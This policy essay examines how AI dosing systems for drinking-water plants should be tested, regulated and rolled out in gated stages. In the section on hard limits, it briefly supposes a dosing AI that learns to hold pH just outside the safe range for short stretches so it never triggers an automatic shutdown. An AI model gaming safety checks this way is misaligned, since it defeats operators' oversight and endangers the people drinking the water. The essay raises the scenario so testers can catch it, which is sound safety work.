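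Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, since a product that meets an official EU standard is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have finished one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, but a company that followed it would still have no agreed way to test a coagulant doser in a storm.

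The delay is one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for listed uses, including water, by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Amended rules on regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in water supply and other listed uses |
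| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

The postponement can also exempt systems installed after it ends. If a provider has lawfully sold or installed one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep supplying the same model after that date without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. In a national rollout, a company could install a doser at one waterworks in November 2027 and the same model at 200 more in 2028, all exempt from those duties.

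A significant change to the design ends the exemption. It is unclear whether retraining a model on a new season's data counts as such a change. If it does, providers would have a reason to leave an old model in place while it drifts. Public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald, so a city-owned water company could lose it then if it counts as a public authority.

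### Regulatory sandboxes and tests at working plants

A regulatory sandbox under *Chapter VI* of the AI Act can include tests in real-world conditions. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the tests run for a limited time before the product goes on sale. According to *Recital 139*, the aims include compliance with the law, legal certainty for companies and better understanding among regulators.

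The amended Act also requires authorities to involve other regulators when a system falls within their field. For a dosing AI, that should include the drinking-water regulator, which is more likely than a general AI authority to ask how the filters perform after a backwash. Taking part in a sandbox is optional, but a company that does so gets a final report that can help it show compliance.

Testing AI on simulators and at most test plants does not require a sandbox. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but Article 60 lets a provider run them outside a sandbox, alone or with a utility, under a real-world testing plan. The July amendment extended this option to more AI in regulated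 products, but providers of AI for the water supply already had it.

Two of Article 60's conditions don't suit a waterworks well. A test can last up to six months and be extended by up to six more, so a provider that doesn't extend it could miss either the spring thaw or the autumn storms. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, but reversing a set-point, which takes an operator seconds, doesn't help customers who have already drunk the water. A cautious plan would let the AI control dosing only where staff can hold the treated water until they have checked it.

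National sandboxes may differ widely in what they test. Divissenko (2026) reports in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission proposed common principles for them in September 2026, in a recommendation that would not be binding.

### What Spain's sandbox tested

Spain has already completed an AI sandbox. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports 44 applications and 11 systems that finished. *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), from AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency, says the organisers had chosen 12 systems in six sectors, including critical infrastructure and essential services. Neither account explains why one system dropped out. Neither names the systems, and "critical infrastructure" could equally mean road traffic or electricity, so it isn't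 known whether any was for water.

The programme had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the AI Act in what AESIA describes as a simulated conformity assessment. The assessment covered risk management, data traceability and human oversight, along with technical measures such as robustness, error rates and demographic bias.

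Robustness tests can be useful for a waterworks if they include faults such as a frozen turbidity reading. But the Spanish accounts don't mention storms, failed pumps or any other physical stress. They mainly describe practice in completing the AI Act's paperwork, and the main published product was a set of 16 non-binding compliance guides. That 11 of 12 systems finished is therefore no evidence of how often such systems fail in operation.

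The technical sandbox planned by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, is closer to engineering practice. Water companies would benefit from combining Spain's check of the provider's documents with a technical test like Ofgem's, but using water-specific faults. Spain may be able to try this, because a bill its government approved in May 2026 would let sector authorities create their own sandboxes.

### England and Wales

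Ofwat published its AI adoption plan for the water industry in England and Wales on 12 June 2026. Whittaker describes it as a foundation for later work, well short of a full regulatory framework. Ofwat intends to study how companies use AI, write guidance on principles and data, support innovation, track adoption, and build its own skills. Companies remain responsible for what their AI does, and all their existing legal duties still apply.

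The plan appears to require very little testing. Neither Whittaker nor Kurrant's *Ofwat Backs AI For The Water Sector* (2026) reports any test that a company must pass before an AI sets a dose or moves a valve. Kurrant also reports that companies showed limited immediate interest in the sandboxes that Ofwat wants to explore. This may be partly because of poor data, which the companies named as their biggest obstacle to using AI. A company that can't supply reliable turbidity records would get little from a sandbox that replays them.

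Ofwat also has limited time to follow up, because the government plans to abolish it. In England, a new regulator will combine Ofwat's work with functions from the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Environment Agency, according to the trade association techUK. In Wales, Ofwat's economic role will pass to Natural Resources Wales. The law firm CMS expects the change to take at least a couple of years and to need a new act of Parliament. Ofwat describes its plan as its "best intentions" for the period before then, and its successors could drop the plan.

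The merger of England's water regulators could make testing easier to enforce. Today one body limits what companies can charge customers and another checks water quality. A single regulator could refuse to let a company charge customers for an AI rollout until it had seen the turbidity results from testing.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The joint guidance, the AI Act and Ofwat's plan do not make sandbox results a condition for rolling out AI across a country's water utilities, though a national water law elsewhere may. Water-quality law binds utilities everywhere discussed here, but it mostly sets limits for the water itself. A utility can therefore comply for years with a doser that nobody has tested in storm conditions, then breach the limits when a storm comes.

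The strongest reason for a binding rule is that the company choosing the tests doesn't bear the whole risk. Households usually can't change their water supplier, and they can't see a turbidity of 1 NTU. If many utilities run the same program and one company skips a test, a fault also goes undiscovered at the others. A rule could also require companies to publish the turbidity records and override counts that are missing from K-water's accounts.

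Opponents can point to the AI Act, because the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The burden is heaviest for small suppliers, and 16 smaller firms built K-water's system at Hwaseong. The Act now lets small firms use simpler documentation, but they still have to produce it.

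Utilities and suppliers may also do no more than the law requires. Milwaukee's staff measured turbidity only as often as the rules required, which was far too rarely in 1993. If a law listed ten test storms, suppliers would have an incentive to tune their software to those ten.

Published results from AI rollouts mostly show savings on chemicals, electricity and inspections, and finding a dangerous fault is worth postponing those savings for a year. A rule that delays AI for two years could do harm if AI prevents accidents like those at Walkerton and Pembury, which happened under conventional control. However, this objection is weaker because rollouts have not shown fewer contamination incidents.

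On balance, a binding duty to test and publish seems better than writing exact tests into law. The regulator could keep the stress scenarios and pass marks in a document that it revises after each serious accident, and keep some scenarios secret from suppliers. The duty should depend on what a failure could do to the water, regardless of what the supplier calls its product or how small the utility is.

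The cost to each utility would depend heavily on who pays for the tests. Suppose a thorough set costs $500,000. K-water's AI saves about $45,000 a year in chemicals at each plant, so a utility that paid for its own tests at a single plant would need about 11 years to recover the money. If 43 plants shared the tests, their combined savings would cover the cost in about three months. A government that makes testing compulsory should therefore probably fund a shared test programme and leave each utility to pay only for checks specific to its own river, filters and staff.

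## How test results should decide each step of a rollout

A shared test programme protects people only if its results can stop a rollout. The rollout therefore needs gates, which are decision points that a system passes only by achieving stated test results. The water sector already uses similar gates for filters and disinfection equipment, and much of the method also applies to operational AI.

### How regulators approve a filter

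In the US, cartridge and membrane filters earn official credit for removing germs by passing a challenge test. A laboratory adds microbes or similar particles to water, runs the water through the filter and counts how many get through. The result is a log removal value. One log means a tenth of the particles get through, two logs a hundredth, and three logs a thousandth.

Federal rules in the eCFR's *Additional filtration toolbox components* require water systems to report cartridge filter test results to the state. For a large batch of filters, the score is the 10th percentile, which about nine in ten filters exceed, so a few excellent filters can't make up for poor ones. Manufacturers must retest if they change the design in a way that could affect removal. The rules also set a safety factor of one log for a single cartridge filter. If one particle in 1,000 gets through in the test, the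 utility may assume only that the filter stops all but one in 100. In Texas, the state regulator sets the value for each model, according to TCEQ's *Membrane Challenge Studies, Cartridge Filter Systems, and Alternative Membrane Filter Monitoring*.

Wisconsin's rule for membranes, which Justia reproduces, sets a membrane's credit at the lower of what it removed in the challenge test and what the plant's own integrity tests can confirm while the membrane is in service.

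All of this could apply to a dosing AI. Its score would come from its worst runs, and planners would assume that it fails ten times as often in service as in the tests. Under the Wisconsin condition, the AI's authority would depend on what the plant can measure. It would have less control at a plant with one turbidity meter than at a plant with two, however well it did in the sandbox.

Good laboratory results don't always hold at a real site, even for a filter. In a field test, EPA found that a water purifier's membranes removed fewer bacterial spores than the same fibres had in the laboratory. Either the membranes leaked or spores were coming loose from the clean side, and EPA sent two modules back to the laboratory to find out which.

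One type of hard-to-catch particle can test a filter severely, but an AI has no equivalent single test. It might handle a storm or a broken meter alone, but fail when both happen together.

WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) uses validation to gather evidence that a safeguard can control a hazard, operational monitoring to show whether the safeguard is still working, and verification to check whether the whole plan delivers safe water. For AI, sandbox tests serve as validation, live turbidity and chlorine readings as monitoring, and water-quality compliance checks and audits as verification.

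WHO doesn't count monitoring alone as a safeguard, because a reading prevents nothing, but it does count a turbidity meter that automatically shuts down the plant above a set limit. By that standard, an AI that detects a bad dose and raises an alarm is a safeguard only if the alarm reliably leads to action.

Some regulators have not yet included AI in this system. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance and codes of practice* lists documents on safety plans and ultraviolet disinfection, but none of the titles mentions AI.

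### Six gates

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the joint guidance from CISA and its partners sets pass marks for a waterworks, so the numbers in this table are proposals. An absolute limit is one that the AI must never cause the plant to violate.

| Gate | Evidence needed | Pass mark | Who decides | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation to test plant | At least 300 runs of each stress scenario, in a simulator that has reproduced a real incident | No breach of an absolute limit; averages no worse than conventional control | Utility's engineers, using an independent tester's results | Any breach, or a serious error in the simulator |
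| 2. Test plant to shadow mode | About 300 bad set-points, including ones the AI proposed during development; physical runs of each scenario the plant can stage | Hard limits or fallback stop every bad set-point before it causes a breach | Water-quality manager | A breach, a failed fallback, or delays unlike the simulator's |
| 3. Shadow mode to advisory mode | A full seasonal cycle of live data; jar tests when the AI and operators disagree widely | No recommendation that would probably have caused a breach; about one false alarm a week at most | Water-quality manager, with the results sent to the regulator | A dangerous recommendation, or too many false alarms |
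| 4. Advisory mode to closed loop at one site | Days with and without advice, chosen at random; drills that include bad advice | Operators reject all dangerous advice in the drills; no real recommendation would have caused a breach | Drinking-water regulator | Operators accept dangerous advice or take over too late |
| 5. One site to a few | A full seasonal cycle of closed-loop control | No breach caused by the AI; filtered water no worse than under conventional control | Drinking-water regulator | A breach, or worse water in any season |
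| 6. Each wave to the next | Retests at every new site; fault, override and turbidity records from all earlier sites | Every site passes separately; engineers have explained every serious fault | Drinking-water regulator | The same fault at two sites, or a failed retest |

The manager who promised the savings shouldn't decide whether the AI passes any of these gates. The water-quality manager has less to gain from the savings and should decide the gates before gate 4. From gate 4 onwards, someone outside the company should decide, because the AI will soon be able to act on customers' water without approval.

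A system that fails should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If an AI in advisory mode recommends a dangerous dose during an algal bloom, for example, engineers should add a bloom to the simulator and restart testing there. Otherwise the next version could fail in the same way.

### Absolute limits and averages

The absolute limits should cover whatever makes water unsafe or leaves people without it: filtered turbidity above 1 NTU, chlorine below the legal minimum, pressure below 20 psi, or untreated water entering the network. Chemical use, electricity and sludge can go into an average, because a utility can reasonably accept a little more of one for less of another, but saving electricity should not offset a breach of an absolute limit.

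WaterAdmin would fail gate 1 because it let pressure fall below 20 psi far more often than the built-in rules did, even though it had the best averages in its simulated pipe network.

Some breaches are unavoidable. If a burst main cuts off half a town, pressure will fall whatever the AI does. Testers should therefore run conventional control through the same scenarios and check that a good response exists. An AI should fail the test if it causes a breach or misses a reasonable chance to prevent one.

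Overall scores can also hide a dangerous weakness. An AI that passes 990 of 1,000 runs scores 99%, but if all ten failures came in the 20 runs with a frozen turbidity meter, it failed half of those runs. Each scenario from the accident reports therefore needs its own score, which good results on calm days can't raise.

### What twelve weeks without a failure proves

Suppose an AI sets a dose every hour for 12 weeks, as long as KICT's trial in South Korea, and none of its 2,016 decisions is bad enough to breach an absolute limit. If each decision has a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

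(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

For 2,016 decisions, p is about 0.15%. Engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than that.

Even a low failure rate can mean many failures once the AI runs at many plants. Hourly dosing at 44 plants, about as many as K-water has equipped, means 385,440 decisions a year. The trial can't rule out a failure rate of 0.15%, which would mean about 570 failures a year, though the true number could be zero.

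Showing that the AI would fail less than once a year across all 44 plants requires about 3 × 385,440 decisions without a failure, which would take one plant 132 years. All 44 plants together could make that many decisions in three years, but only after the rollout that the evidence was supposed to justify.

The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they are not. The river usually changes little from one hour to the next, and the same meter measures it. Failures are likely to cluster in storms and equipment faults. A 12-week trial with no storms provides no evidence about storm performance, and one with four storms tests it only four times. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per storm.

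How serious 570 failures would be also depends on whether they cluster. They could be isolated bad hours spread over the year, most too short to matter, or 13 consecutive hours in which the same fault made all 44 plants dose wrongly.

### What changes the answer

Hard limits can greatly reduce the number of bad set-points that reach the equipment. If they stop 99%, the upper bound of 570 falls to about six. Fallback can then catch some of the rest before the water leaves the plant. The table starts from 570 and assumes that fallback catches 90% of what the limits miss.

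| Share of bad set-points that hard limits stop | Failures a year without fallback | Failures a year with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 57 |
| 50% | 285 | 29 |
| 99% | 5.7 | 0.6 |

With 99% protection, the evidence needed to show fewer than one failure a year drops from 132 plant-years to 1.3, even without fallback. Four plants could collect that in four months, but they would miss most of the seasons.

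The 99% figure needs its own test, in which the limits stop every one of about 300 bad set-points. The choice of set-points matters because any sensible limit stops a value of 11,000 when the normal value is 100. If half of the AI's actual mistakes are plausible doses, such as 24 milligrams per litre when the correct dose is 30, the limits may stop only the other half. Gate 2 therefore includes bad doses that the AI proposed during development.

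The two columns can also be too optimistic because they are based on the assumption that fallback works independently of the limits. If both depend on the same turbidity meter, a fault in that meter can disable both, as happened with the alarm and shutdown at Oxford, Massachusetts.

Deliberate stress tests make up for the shortage of storms. If each of 44 plants has 20 serious storms a year, the total is 880, and showing fewer than one storm failure a year across all the plants takes about 2,640 simulated storms without a failure. A fast simulator could run those in days. The 300 runs at gate 1 show only that the failure rate is below 1%, which would still allow nearly nine storm failures a year. Those 300 runs are enough for rarer events, such as a power cut during a flood, but common scenarios need more.

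### Can hard limits replace testing?

Hard limits can make some harmful actions impossible on some equipment. If the local controller won't close a valve in less than two minutes, and two minutes is slow enough to prevent water hammer in that pipe, the AI can't cause a surge by closing the valve too fast. If limits like this prevented every harmful action, engineers would need to test only the limits. That would save a lot of time, because limits are simple and people can check them line by line.

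Dosing is different because the safe range changes with the water. In the example of a cautious trial, the limit is 36 to 44 milligrams per litre, so if a storm required 50, every permitted dose would be too low. A program could adjust the range as the river changes, but that program would then be the real safeguard and would need the testing that the AI was supposed to avoid.

Harm can also come from a series of allowed actions. Coliban Water in Australia, an example in WHO's manual, aims for a pH of 6.0 to 6.5 during coagulation. Staff get an alert if the pH stays below 5.8 or above 6.8 for 15 minutes. If it stays below 5.5 or above 7.0 for 45 minutes, the plant shuts down automatically. The delays prevent needless shutdowns, but an AI could hold the pH at 5.4 for 40 minutes, correct it briefly and repeat this. An AI that loses points for each shutdown might learn to do so. Testers should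 try such patterns, and the plant could limit the total time the pH spends outside the range each day.

Narrow limits also restrict the benefit. An AI that may change the conventional dose by only 2% can save at most 2% of the chemical. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, warns that simple limits can leave an AI merely imitating the limiter, and that a backup has to take over while the system can still reach a safe state. In the storm drill, the dose correction came too late for the water already in the tanks, which the operator had to send to waste.

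Good limits reduce the amount of testing needed, as the calculation shows, but testing must still measure how often the AI chooses a wrong dose that the limits allow.

### What the safety standards offer

TR 5469 is the most detailed international document on AI in safety systems. It sorts uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function, which is a function that keeps equipment in a safe state.

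| Usage level | Role of the AI | Likely waterworks example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | AI that decides when to shut down the plant |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | AI that diagnoses faults in the shutdown equipment |
| B1 and B2 | Helps to develop the safety system | AI that helps engineers write the shutdown program |
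| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that sets doses, with a separate automatic shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI in a properly isolated shadow mode |

A supplier would probably prefer level D, where existing safety methods are enough. But one example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. A dosing AI does this, because more bad doses mean more shutdowns. Level A1 would fit better if a regulator regards correct dosing as a safety function in itself, a view that Milwaukee's outbreak supports.

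The levels can be hard to tell apart. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe an AI that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. They place the AI at level D, but it is meant to help operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary. It would therefore change how often the shutdown has to act, which points to level C. The AI and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings, so a bad sensor could cause errors in both.

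The level matters partly because, at every level except D, TR 5469 requires training to finish before the AI goes into use. A dosing AI that adjusts itself every second would therefore not fit the scheme, even if continued learning helps it keep up with the seasons.

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods were good enough for Class III in 2024, except at level D. Deep neural networks tend to fall into Class II or III, so a utility that buys one for dosing may have no accepted method to apply.

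TR 5469 supports the kind of statistical calculation above, with the same warning that the result holds only if the test data resemble the conditions in service. It also suggests including rare but serious events in proportion to their risk, which means testing far more storms than a normal year would bring.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers advice but sets no requirements. The first part of its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards institute. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. ISO's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, which will cover the statistics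 of reliability, is at an earlier stage. A regulator that wants gates in the next year or two will have to write its own.

### Keeping some scenarios secret

Developers should know what kinds of trouble to expect, including storms, frozen meters and power cuts, but not every detail, or they could tune their software to the test. The regulator could publish two-thirds of the scenarios and withhold the rest, which would use different timings and combinations of faults. All the scenarios should stay within the conditions the AI is supposed to handle.

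Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test. An AI that fails one run in 100 has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the supplier makes trivial changes and tries ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 40%. The regulator should therefore record every attempt, ask what the supplier fixed, and use new scenarios for the next attempt. Once a supplier has learned why its AI failed a secret scenario, the regulator can publish that scenario.

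Real incidents can supply replacement test scenarios. After a serious fault at any plant, the regulator should turn the fault into a scenario and run every approved system through it.

### Rolling out in waves

A country with 44 plants could move from one plant to three more, then ten, then the remaining 30. The three should be difficult and varied, such as a small plant with few staff, a direct filtration plant with no settling tank, and a plant on a river that floods. Starting with the three best plants would produce better early results but leave the hardest problems for the last 30.

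Every plant should repeat some tests. Engineers need to check its hard limits, instruments and fallback, replay its own worst days in a simulator, and run drills with its staff. They should begin by walking through the plant. WHO describes an Australian plant where a field inspection found an old valve missing from the draft diagram, so a simulator built from that diagram would have left it out too. Opening the valve would have sent untreated river water straight into the town's pipes.

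Fallback also needs a physical test. WHO's example of validating backup power is to show that it switches on when the mains fail and can run the pumps for long enough. Such a test might have revealed the faulty generator at Cramptons Road before the power cut.

Each site also needs a full seasonal cycle in shadow mode, because its spring thaw, algae and storms may differ from those at the first plant. Later sites can run in shadow mode while the AI controls the earlier ones, which limits the delay.

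Plants that rely on each other for emergency water should be in different waves, so that if the AI fails at one, its neighbour can still help. The regulator should also keep a register of which software version each plant runs. RAND Europe reports that there is no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. It is developing a framework that would track how dependent operators are on AI, where weaknesses come from and how well prepared operators are. A version register would supply part of the measure of dependence at little cost.

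### Updates and retraining

Rolling out the system in waves loses much of its value if the supplier can later update all 44 plants overnight. An update should go through the same stages as the original system, starting at one plant, with the old version ready to be restored.

Even a rollout in waves can miss a seasonal fault. An update in June that makes the AI worse at handling meltwater could pass through every wave by October without trouble, then fail everywhere in March. Testers should replay past thaws and storms before each update, and about a quarter of the plants could keep the old version until the new one has run for a full year. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so it helps if the supplier keeps them separate from changes to the dosing model.

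A retrained model needs new tests even if its design stays the same. Simethy and colleagues trained their wastewater models ten times from different random starting points. One model's error ranged from 9% lower to 17% higher than that of the reference model trained from the same starting point. A retrained dosing model might be better on average but have a weakness that the old one lacked.

The amount of testing should depend on the change. A new screen layout needs a check that operators still read it correctly. A retrained model should repeat gate 1 and spend some weeks in shadow mode. If the supplier adds a sensor or asks for wider limits, the system should return to the test plant.

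Regulators already handle membrane changes this way. When the Green Area Water & Sanitary Authority in Oregon wanted to replace its membrane modules with a newer model from the same product line, the Oregon Health Authority reviewed the plans and gave conditional approval. The utility had to verify the integrity test settings and program them into its control system.

A country could also reduce common-cause failure by using two AI systems from different suppliers. TR 5469 recommends differences in teams, training data, hardware and sensors, because two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. But two systems need two sets of tests, and staff who move between plants would have to learn both. For a country with 44 plants, staggered updates and a conventional fallback are probably better first steps.

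### When to withdraw the AI

Utilities and regulators should agree on rules for withdrawing an AI system before the rollout, when nobody yet has savings to lose. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) offers a precedent. When a treatment process earns credit through a demonstration, the state may set criteria to check that the approved conditions still hold in routine operation.

| Trigger | Response |
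|---|---|
| An essential instrument fails, or readings leave the range the AI was tested on | Fallback at that plant until staff fix the problem or test the new conditions |
| Operators override the AI twice as often as usual | Return to advisory mode while engineers find out why |
| The AI causes a breach of an absolute limit | Fallback at that plant; urgent checks at every plant with the same version |
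| The same serious fault appears at two plants | Fallback at every plant with that version |
| Staff fail a manual-dosing drill | No closed-loop control on that shift until they pass |

If a system really causes fewer than one serious failure a year across the country, the chance of two independent failures in the same month is about one in 300. If two do occur in one month, the regulator should conclude that the original estimate was probably wrong, or that the failures share a cause.

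Withdrawing an AI from 44 plants on the same day could itself cause problems. CISA advises that operators' incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. For a national system, somebody also has to check that enough trained people are on duty if every plant needs them at once. If not, conventional automation has to be able to run the plants on its own, and the utilities should prove this in a drill before the last wave.

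### Are the gates worth the cost?

Requiring an AI to pass tests before each step of a rollout delays savings. K-water's AI saves about $2 million a year in chemicals across 43 plants, so postponing closed-loop dosing for a year would cost a similar company at most that much. The cost should be lower, because operators can save chemicals by following the AI's advice in the meantime. Savings on machinery inspection don't depend on letting the AI set doses. If an AI could prevent serious outbreaks, delay would do much more harm, and a regulator would have good reason to introduce fault detection sooner while still testing dose control in full.

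A shared test programme would spare small utilities most of the cost of testing. The US has a precedent in the EPA's verification programme, which published reviewed performance data for buyers and permitting bodies to speed up the use of better environmental technology. In one of its tests, the organisation NSF tested a manufacturer's membrane and wrote the report. A small utility would still have to pay for its own site checks, but those can be fairly cheap. Green Area's plan review cost $825, although its own staff time would have been extra.

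WHO also lets small, simple supplies validate most of their safeguards by informal judgement. That is reasonable for a fence around a water intake, because an inspector can see the gaps. Nobody can judge a neural network by looking at it, so a small works that can't complete the site tests should keep the AI in advisory mode or do without it.

The strongest of the three objections is that manual control has never faced such tests. Operators were in charge during the Milwaukee and Walkerton outbreaks, and they had not had to pass 300 simulated storms first. Demanding perfection from the AI could keep a worse system in place.

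Sandbox trials should also include operators and conventional automation, tested on a sample of the same scenarios. If they fail more often than the AI, the regulator will have a reason to move faster, and the utility will have found a danger that already exists. But failure rates don't show whether plants would fail at the same time. Suppose separate crews each mishandle two storms in 100, while the AI mishandles one in 100 but makes the same mistake at every plant. The AI would halve the average number of failures, yet one widespread storm could leave the whole country with unsafe water. A shared AI should therefore have to do clearly better than the people it replaces, though the margin can be smaller if the plants have independent limits and a working fallback.
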